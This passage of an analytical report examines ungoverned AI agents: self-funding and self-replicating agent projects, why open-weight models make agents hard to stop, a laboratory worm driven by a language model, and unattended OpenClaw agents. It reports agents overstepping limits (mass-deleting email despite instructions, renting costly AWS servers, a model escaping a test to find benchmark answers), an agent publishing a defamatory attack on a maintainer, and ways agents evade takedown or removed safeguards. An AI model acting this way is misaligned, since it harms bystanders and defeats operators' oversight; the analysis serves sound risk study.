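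Spore.fun, which began later in 2024, added reproduction. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) credits it to Marvin Tong of Phala and calls it a "hunger games for AI agents". Each agent issues a token, and the money from the token pays for the agent's sealed computing. When the total value of its tokens reaches $500,000, the agent can have two children. Holders of the parent's tokens vote on the children's traits, and agents whose tokens fail are supposed to die out. Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun in *Spore in the Wild* (2025) as an experiment in evolution outside the laboratory.

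The agents did compete and reproduce. According to Hu and Fangting's summary, some survived and others went extinct under market pressure, some exploited the platform's rules, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. But selection favoured agents whose tokens people wanted to buy, which tests popularity more than useful work. Token holders also kept some power, since they chose the children's traits and could sell their tokens.

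In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that even the person who deploys a Spore.fun agent cannot control or terminate it alone. That may be true of the deployer, but the agents run on Phala's cloud. TEE_HEE also used a Phala framework, and Nous Research acknowledges that an administrator of that framework can stop the whole virtual machine. The agents therefore depend on a company and a token market instead of on their deployer. In July 2026 the directory The Grid still listed the Spore platform as live, but the listing does not show whether any of its agents were running.

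### Automaton and Buterin's objection

Automaton was a more direct attempt at a self-sovereign agent. Sigil Wen published it in February 2026 as open-source code that anyone could install. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes it as the first AI able to "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve" without a human. When first started, the program creates a wallet and begins following a founding instruction from its creator. It can edit its own code while running. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton replicates by paying for a new machine, putting money in the wallet of a new "child" agent and writing the child's founding instruction.

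Each child has its own wallet, as in the independent arrangement that Qu and colleagues expected to come later. The design has two safeguards. The creator may inspect every change an automaton makes to itself, and each automaton carries a short constitution that it cannot edit. The constitution requires it never to harm anyone, to live by honest work, and to accept death rather than break the first rule. But the licence lets anyone alter the code, so a user can remove the constitution before starting an agent.

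In practice the automatons depended on their maker. They ran on Conway Research's Conway Cloud service, where most of the available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes the project as an open-source body with a closed-source "vital system". Wen was also paying for much of the computing. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an unofficial summary of an interview, reports his claim that thousands of automatons were running and that they used up server credits within minutes each time he added $1,000. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that those with a profitable method would not advertise it.

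That explanation could be true, but an agent that spends its maker's credits has not met the revenue condition. On Qu and colleagues' scale, Automaton had much of the software for level 4, but at least some of its agents had a sponsor, as agents do at level 1. It is unclear how many of its agents were still running by late 2026.

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which automatons hold their wallets. He answered Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, his main concern was the "feedback distance" between people and AI systems. The longer an AI acts before a person corrects it, the further it can go in pursuit of the wrong goal, and an agent with its own money can act for a long time. Buterin added that AI systems already produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems,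 and that Ethereum exists to give people more freedom, which does not require giving freedom to machines.

He also objected that these agents are not really sovereign, because they rely on centralised companies for their models. This dependence reduces the danger in his first objection, since a company that supplies the model can also cut the agent off. Removing the dependence to make an agent truly sovereign would increase the feedback distance. Wen argued that his approach is safer because it is better to develop autonomous agents in public than in private. Publishing the design lets critics study it, but also gives it to people who don't share Wen's rules.

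*Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, which claimed to be an encrypted network where agents could launch and copy themselves "without centralized gatekeepers" and without depending on a single host. The essay says it was probably a cryptocurrency scam that would never work, but considers it plausible that someone would build a working equivalent within about a year. Such a network would make agents much harder to take down, though they would still have to pay to run on it.

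### Whether giving up control frees the maker

Builders may also hope that if an agent has no owner, nobody can be sued for what it does. Courts currently hold people and companies responsible for software. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against a chatbot's developers go ahead after a teenager's suicide. They expect such claims to become harder to pursue once an agent has rewritten its code and produced several generations of copies, because the harmful behaviour may barely resemble anything the developer wrote. Hu and Rong add that responsibility is spread across designers, hardware suppliers, network operators and investors, none of whom controls the whole system.

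American courts have dealt with two blockchain projects whose makers gave up control. Both cases bear on whether that strategy works, though neither involved an AI agent.

The first was Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose token holders vote on its decisions. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company that offered a trading service on Ethereum, and in 2021 they transferred control of it to a DAO. Kistner told supporters that the founders would then have no way to comply when regulators asked them to. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, pursued them anyway, and in 2022 the founders and their company settled for $250,000. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a federal court in California held that the DAO could itself be sued as an association, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down. The ruling is a weak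 precedent because the DAO never defended itself. Still, transferring control to voters protected neither the founders nor the group, because the voters were people who controlled the service.

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where each payment came from. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove its core programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block property, and the court reasoned that a program nobody can own, alter or withhold from others is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

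A Dutch court convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. The prosecutors pointed to the developers' continued involvement, such as running the website that most people used to access the service, and profiting from it.

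Giving up control thus helped protect the Tornado Cash programs but not their makers. A maker who gives up control may no longer have a duty to intervene, since a court can hardly order someone to do the impossible, but is still responsible for launching the program and for taking money from it. A developer who hopes to escape liability would also have to give up the income, which rules out the shared and taxed wallets that profit-seeking developers are likely to prefer.

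Today's agents would also gain less from the Fifth Circuit's reasoning than Tornado Cash did. A program on Ethereum needs no upkeep and has copies on thousands of computers around the world, whereas an AI agent needs a server and a model that somebody owns. Even with no owner of the agent to summon, a court can order the host to turn off the server, or it can freeze money that passes through an exchange. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend that the law allow an agent's funds to be seized and keep some liability for people who enabled or benefited from its release.

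Anonymity protects an operator better than ownerlessness does, and it lets the operator keep both control and the profits. The operator of hackerbot-claw, for example, has so far not been identified. Avoiding takedown is a stronger reason to build an agent with no owner, because a platform can close an account without finding its owner, and the agent then survives only if it can move or do without the account. But a builder can give an agent that ability and still keep the keys. Sealing the keys for good makes most sense for someone who believes that agents should be free, or who has to convince investors that nobody can take the money. As far as anyone has shown, the agents that such people have launched were funded by token sales or by their makers, and TEE_HEE and the automatons also relied on models that a company could withdraw.

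## The case that open-weight models decide the matter

TEE_HEE's makers locked themselves out of its accounts, but the company that supplied its model could still have blocked its requests. No company can do that to an agent that runs on its own copy of an open-weight model. Some people who worry about ungoverned agents therefore care more about which model an agent uses than about how it lost its operator.

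A model provider can read an agent's requests, work out what it is doing and stop answering, whether the agent's operator released it on purpose, forgot it or died. It can also do this to many agents at once. If Anthropic refused all requests from agents with their own wallets, every such agent running on Claude would have to find another model or stop. Once a capable model's weights are public, no company has this power over the agents that run on them, and anyone who wants to stop those agents has to find them one by one. On this view, careless and reckless people determine how many agents lose their operators, but whether anyone else can then stop those agents depends on whether the weights are public.

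*Personality Self-Replicators* lists four main ways to stop an agent from outside: through its host, its model provider, its money or a security flaw in its framework. According to the essay, stopping an agent would range from simple to very difficult, and a hard case would be one that uses an open model on a network with no central host. The essay also said, in early 2026, that only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long. However, four of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had already run for two weeks on the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

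### What happens when somebody reports an agent

Suppose an agent sends fake invoices to hundreds of small firms, and one firm complains to the agent's email service, which closes the account. The agent is still running and could open another, so an investigator tries to stop the agent itself.

If the agent uses a closed model, the investigator can ask the provider for help. A provider that keeps records can search them for the text of the invoices, find the account that requested the invoices and close that account. The framework may then switch to a second provider, and the investigator has to ask again. The investigator may also start with the wrong company, since outsiders often can't tell which model an agent uses. An operator can make the agent harder to trace by spreading its work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. But only a limited number of companies sell capable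 closed models, and the agent stops once they have all refused to serve it.

If an agent runs on weights that its operator downloaded, its requests never leave the operator's machine, so the model's developer has no record of them and no account to close. An investigator has to trace the machine instead. A hosting company can turn off a rented server, but if the machine is in somebody's house, the investigator needs the internet provider to identify the customer and may need the police to go any further.

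Many agents fall between these two cases, because their operators rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it for them. That company can close the account, but other companies sell access to the same model, so the agent can continue elsewhere. The model's developer has no technical means of making all of them refuse.

| | Closed model from its provider | Open-weight model rented from another company | Open-weight model on the operator's machine |
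|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the agent's requests | The provider | The company that runs the model | Only someone with access to the machine |
| What the developer can do | Close the account or retire the model | Nothing to copies already downloaded | Nothing to copies already downloaded |
| What the agent needs after a refusal | A different model from another provider | The same model from another company | Does not arise |
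| Who can stop it without the operator | The provider or the agent's host | The agent's host, or every company that sells the model | Whoever controls the machine, its power or its connection |

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are ordinary files, and a downloaded copy works without any connection to the developer. The developer can delete the originals or publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone delete or replace a copy. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it requires suing a user, and an ownerless agent has no user.

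The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose who has access, and withdraw the model. It says a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these abilities.

In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The provider of a closed model could respond to such an incident by changing the model for everyone. Moonshot AI had already published K3's weights, so it could improve the next version but could not alter the copies people had downloaded.

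The permanence of open weights also helps agents that nobody meant to release. Companies regularly retire closed models, and an abandoned agent that depends on one stops when the provider withdraws it, unless the operator configured a fallback. A provider can't withdraw weights already saved on someone else's disk, so an agent that uses them can keep running. AISI counts this permanence among the benefits of open models, because users get a dependable model that no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model, for example, would value that.

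### How well safeguards survive publication

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. The provider of a closed model can also monitor its use, block dangerous requests with filters, and ban offenders. A model with published weights retains only the safeguards trained into it, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

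In 2026, AISI's testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused, but the refusals barely hindered the tests. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped develop attacks on software without objecting.

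Refusals can still protect an agent against outsiders. When Claude refused hackerbot-claw's orders, the attacker had no way to retrain it. But an operator with the weights can remove the refusals. Refusal training also covers what people ask a model to do, and does not help the model detect that its operator has gone.

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out material related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted later attempts to restore the missing knowledge for much longer than models with other safeguards did. But they could still use the information when somebody supplied it, and an agent that can search the web may find it for itself.

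Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained on hacking material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the version meant for publication and 33.3% for the older K3. Filtering removed about a tenth of the new model's measured ability, while other improvements had more than doubled it. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these results.

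According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who found K3.1 Pro too limited could download V4.1-Flash instead. As in the example of the twenty laboratories, the least careful developer determines what everyone can download.

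### How far open models trail closed ones

Safeguards matter less if open models are too weak to run an agent well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also says either kind of model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Much of a neglected agent's work, such as checking listings and writing to sellers, is far shorter than that.

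AISI's July estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the network exercise weaker evidence, because it has fewer tests of that kind and cannot tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

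The real lags may be longer than these, because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that compares public benchmarks with private ones, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But it notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because they often use open models through outside companies that may run them badly. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

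Three major open models have appeared since the start of October. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable American open-weight model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights followed in early November. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

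*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo led the American open models with 323, which put it 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and K3.1 Pro's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights.

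The gap looks wider on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from 16 October, before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures cannot show whether the gap has grown since July.

The lag between closed and open models mainly delays when ungoverned agents gain new abilities. If a closed model can keep an agent solvent or break into other machines, defenders have a few months before an open model can probably do the same, and after that nobody can take the ability away.

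### The University of Toronto's worm

The most direct evidence for the view comes from a worm that researchers built and tested in isolation. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could direct a program that spreads by itself across many different kinds of machine. They chose an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor so that the worm would not need a provider that could monitor it or cut it off.

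The researchers released the worm on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. They had given every machine a common security weakness of the kind found in real company networks. The worm ran for seven days without human help, and they repeated the experiment 15 times.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses and gained high-level control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network. It installed working copies of itself on 20.4 machines, or 62%. The copying continued for about five generations on average, and for seven in the longest chain. The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

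The worm ran its model on infected machines that had suitable processors, and its copies on weaker devices relied on those machines. An ordinary agent on open weights still needs someone to provide a computer and pay for electricity, but the worm took both from its victims. The model it carried was also much smaller than Kimi K3, which an ordinary computer could not run.

However, the researchers had planted a weakness on every machine, so the 70% is not a forecast for real networks, which may also have few computers able to run the model. The success figures measure how far the worm spread, not how long it would survive once people started removing it. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have hidden it. They released their results as a preprint during peer review and withheld details that others would need to repeat the work.

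If someone released such a worm and lost control of it, the owner of each infected machine could still wipe that machine, but no single party could stop the whole worm. Another experiment, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), found that several open-weight models could copy themselves, including their weights, from one test machine to the next.

### The marginal-risk argument

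Defenders of open models accept that nobody can recall a model once it is released, but ask how much harm its release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that policymakers should consider the marginal risk, meaning the extra risk compared with closed models and older technology. To assess it, an analyst first has to specify the threat, then establish how common the harm is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst can then show what open models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

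The US government took the same approach in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

The argument is strong for ungoverned agents that are harmless or merely annoying. An agent that bids on maps for a dead collector would behave much the same on a closed model until its credit ran out. Worms that nobody can call back also existed before AI agents. Guan and colleagues cite WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 without any AI. But they also explain that an ordinary worm can exploit only the flaws its author chose, so fixing those flaws stops it, whereas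 their worm uses a language model to look for a different way into each machine. This is evidence of marginal risk for one kind of agent, though so far only from a laboratory.

Both 2024 documents also assessed much weaker models. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, was only 71 days behind the closed models. Open models are therefore no closer to the frontier now than the best of them was then, but the frontier models are much more capable. A government that compared open models only with the closed models of the day could find a small marginal risk every year while the total risk kept growing.

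Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Moonshot says open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety group SaferAI replies that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

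An October finding from Epoch AI supports Papadatos on timing. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but they still have to get the fix to every user.

Open models also have benefits beyond security. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patients' data there. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language that commercial developers have little reason to serve. Open models also give customers an alternative when a provider raises its prices. In AISI's tests, a long hacking exercise cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

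Governments have so far been reluctant to give up these benefits. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. In October, China proposed export controls that would cover AI tools for generating malware. Neither government could recall weights that are already public, so a ban would affect only which models later agents could run on.

### Hosts and money

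An agent running on open weights still needs a computer. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, need a data centre, whose operator can turn the agent off and will do so if nobody pays.

Smaller models weaken this objection. According to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, someone willing to accept an agent about a year behind the best models can run it at home, where it needs only electricity and an internet connection.

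Networks that spread the work over many strangers' computers might eventually host larger models. But Allen and colleagues say developers of decentralised AI have mostly shown that it is feasible and still need to show that it can compete with ordinary data centres on cost.

Cheap open models can also make an agent's money last longer, even when the agent pays a provider to run them. By OpenClaw's figures, an agent that wakes every half hour and sends its whole conversation history each time uses about 4.8 million tokens a day. At the rates in AISI's exercise, this would cost about $4.10 a day on Claude Opus 4.5 and six cents on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A forgotten $100 credit would last less than a month on Opus and more than four years on DeepSeek. These figures are rough because the actual cost depends on the mix of text the agent reads and writes. But a low price may do more to keep a neglected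 agent running than the release of the weights does, and a provider can offer a low price on a closed model too.

### Whether closed models already suffice

Careless operators hardly seem to need open weights. ChaosGPT and, by its own account, hackerbot-claw ran on closed models. Closed models are usually more capable, and someone with a bank card can start using one in minutes without buying hardware. If the first large wave of ungoverned agents comes from people who stop paying attention, most of those people will probably have chosen a model for convenience.

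This is a good objection to the claim that open weights are the main source of ungoverned agents, but open weights still make an agent harder to stop. The operators of ChaosGPT and hackerbot-claw could rely on closed models because they needed them only for days or weeks. An agent meant to outlast its operator would need a model that stays available after the first complaint, and a worm could not depend on an account that one company can close.

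A provider may also never use its power to stop an agent. Providers can act on complaints or suspicious requests, but an unattended agent may produce neither. A closed model will then keep responding to an agent its operator has forgotten, as long as the account has credit.

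## The case that unsupervised hobby agents come first

An agent can become ungoverned simply because its operator stops checking on it. Deliberate release takes an unusual motive, and building an ownerless agent takes skill and money, but almost anyone who sets up a machine to save themselves work will check on it less after a while. On this view, the first large group of ungoverned agents will belong to hobbyists who meant no harm and could have stopped them at any time.

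### OpenClaw and its timer

Most of the evidence comes from OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. He later renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to "Claude", and then OpenClaw by the end of January 2026. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project.

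OpenClaw runs on a person's own computer or a rented server, and its user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar, files and programs. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) notes that OpenClaw loads an agent's persona files at the start of every session without checking who last changed them.

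OpenClaw has a heartbeat timer that wakes the agent every half hour, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic account. Each time, the model receives a standard message with instructions to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. The framework discards that phrase, so even an operator who has asked for messages normally gets none after such a reply. The timer runs day and night unless the operator limits its hours.

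The checklist largely determines what the agent does on these turns. If the file exists but is empty, OpenClaw skips the turn to save money. If the file is missing, the turn goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The documentation lists several other reasons for skipping a turn, such as a busy queue, but not a long silence from the operator. The framework records when the last real message arrived, which is part of what a liveness check would need, but uses that time only to decide when a conversation expires.

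### How many agents there are and who watches them

Zhang and colleagues report over 40,000 active OpenClaw instances, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the operators are monitoring them.

One sign of carelessness is an open control page. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, reported on Twitter that a quick search had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that anyone on the internet could reach. According to Krebs on Security, a stranger who opens such a page can read the agent's passwords and keys, go through months of private messages, and change what the operator sees. An operator might then believe the agent was behaving well while somebody else directed it. Hundreds of pages would be only one or two per cent of 40,000 instances, though a quick search probably missed some.

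OpenClaw can ask for its operator's approval before it runs a command, but Zhang and colleagues explain that this is optional, that not everyone turns it on, and that by default the model's judgement alone is enough to run a command. They add that users commonly write rules such as "default to action, not permission" into the persona files. An approval rule would help prevent mistakes, and it would also stop an unattended agent at the first command that needed approval.

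Many users leave approval off because they installed OpenClaw so they wouldn't have to watch it. The security company Snyk noted testimonials from developers who build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. James Wilson, an editor at the security programme Risky Business, thinks many people install OpenClaw on a laptop without isolating it from their own files. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. These are impressions from people who know the software well, but none of them counted how often operators check on their agents.

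Even a little inattention would produce many unattended agents. If each of 40,000 operators ignored their agent for one week a year, about 770 agents would be unattended at any moment. Deliberate release would produce as many only if one operator in 52 released an agent and all those agents kept running. One week is a guess, but it seems modest for a hobby.

### Moltbook

For a few days in early 2026, the website Moltbook appeared to show a large population of agents acting on their own. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only read. Owners registered their agents by posting a claim on Twitter, and each agent checked the site about every half hour. In less than a week, the site had over 1.5 million registered agents and over 100,000 messages. Agents discussed philosophy and founded a religion with a giant lobster as its figurehead.

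There were probably far fewer active agents than registered ones. The site had roughly one message for every fifteen registered agents, so most had probably never posted. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who found the site's database exposed, counted 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Many of these were probably accounts with no agent behind them, though nobody could closely supervise 88 real agents. By June the site claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, and people had verified about 207,000 of them.

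People also wrote some of the posts. The journalist Reece Rogers got onto the site by copying the commands that agents use. In February the site added a garbled-text puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, but a person can easily pass the puzzle to a model. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which cites the study, notes that that figure might include people who told an agent what to post as well as people who posted by hand.

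Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of unsupervised agents, since whoever wrote or dictated a post was paying attention. It is better evidence that thousands of people were willing to connect an agent to a public forum full of text from strangers and see what happened. One of them was Jack Luo, a computer science student who told his agent to explore such sites. He later discovered it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents, and was screening matches for him. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

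### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that attacked his character and got several facts wrong. It then linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

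Shambaugh reconstructed a timeline of the agent's work from its public activity on GitHub. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Days later it was still sending code to other projects, and nobody had claimed it. Shambaugh had no way to contact the operator, so he used The Shamblog to ask everyone running an OpenClaw agent to "please check in on it and see if this one is yours".

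The operator came forward soon afterwards but stayed anonymous. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

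MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to set its own timed reminders for almost everything, including finding projects, changing their code and answering comments. It also had to keep a blog, so that the operator could read about its work without receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, kept asking for instructions, which gave their operators regular chances to correct them.

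According to the operator, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and nobody read the post before it went online. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack, and the operator never explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh for any personal harm the "experiment" might have done. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

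The operator also published the agent's persona file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had been added. The agent may have added them itself, since OpenClaw's standard persona file invites the agent to edit it. An operator who seldom reads the persona file may therefore be running an agent quite different from the one they set up.

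The only source for all this is an anonymous person. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack by itself at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, at 5%. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cited its unbroken activity, the speed of the research and the prose style, which was very unlike the operator's misspelt post. However, the operator could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and the only independent records cover GitHub. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh suspects this was an opportunist. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) lists the case under a title that includes the word "allegedly".

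If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun was close to unattended when it wrote the attack. Over the next six days it was no longer unattended, because the operator knew about the reaction and had answered the agent's messages. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it, which would make the later harm more a choice than an oversight.

### The DN42 scan

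DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise using the technology that connects the internet's largest networks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked to join on 9 May. The agent introduced itself as friendly and said its user wanted an index of the network. It asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, would expire. Participants told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

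The agent needed its operator's permission to write a few lines of registration code, but it had full access to the operator's AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It rented five machines with 48 processors each and equipment to share the load between them. It then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly and duplicated the whole arrangement. DN42's participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

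Many participants had fun with the agent in their chat channel, and some tried to make it waste traffic. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours, when they noticed a $6,531.30 charge on their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part.

In this case the operator was absent for about a day and came back because of the spending. The delay was partly due to AWS, whose cost figures can be 24 hours old. Its spending alerts use the same figures, so they arrive after the money has been spent. AWS also keeps a log of actions, which shows a newly rented machine within minutes, but an operator has to set up an alert for it in advance. At the rate this agent was spending, it would have cost about $46,000 by the time its key expired.

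A bill is also a poor alarm for most kinds of harm. MJ Rathbun attacked a stranger's reputation without any unusual expense.

### Other lapses in supervision

Even an expert operator who is watching may be unable to stop an agent quickly. In late February Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it.

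Less detailed reports suggest that the problem isn't confined to hobbyists. Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an anonymous website that should be treated with caution, lists a programming agent that deleted the main database and backups of a company, PocketOS. The news aggregator Feedbagel summarises a report that an internal agent at Meta gave an employee bad technical advice, which exposed data to unauthorised people for two hours. Staff at both companies could presumably have stopped the agents, but only after realising that something was wrong. Feedbagel also briefly reports that an agent disrupted Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, and other open-source projects until a Fedora developer discovered it. As with MJ Rathbun, someone who didn't control the agent had to find the problem.

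OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, made set-up easier and faster but still left the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, off by default. More people can now start an agent without learning how to contain it.

### When an operator's power to stop an agent stops mattering

An unattended agent differs from an ownerless one because somebody can stop it, so one could object that it is not truly ungoverned. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, could have turned off the virtual machine within a minute. But Shambaugh could neither turn off the machine nor find the person who could, so to him an unattended agent and an ownerless one would have looked the same.

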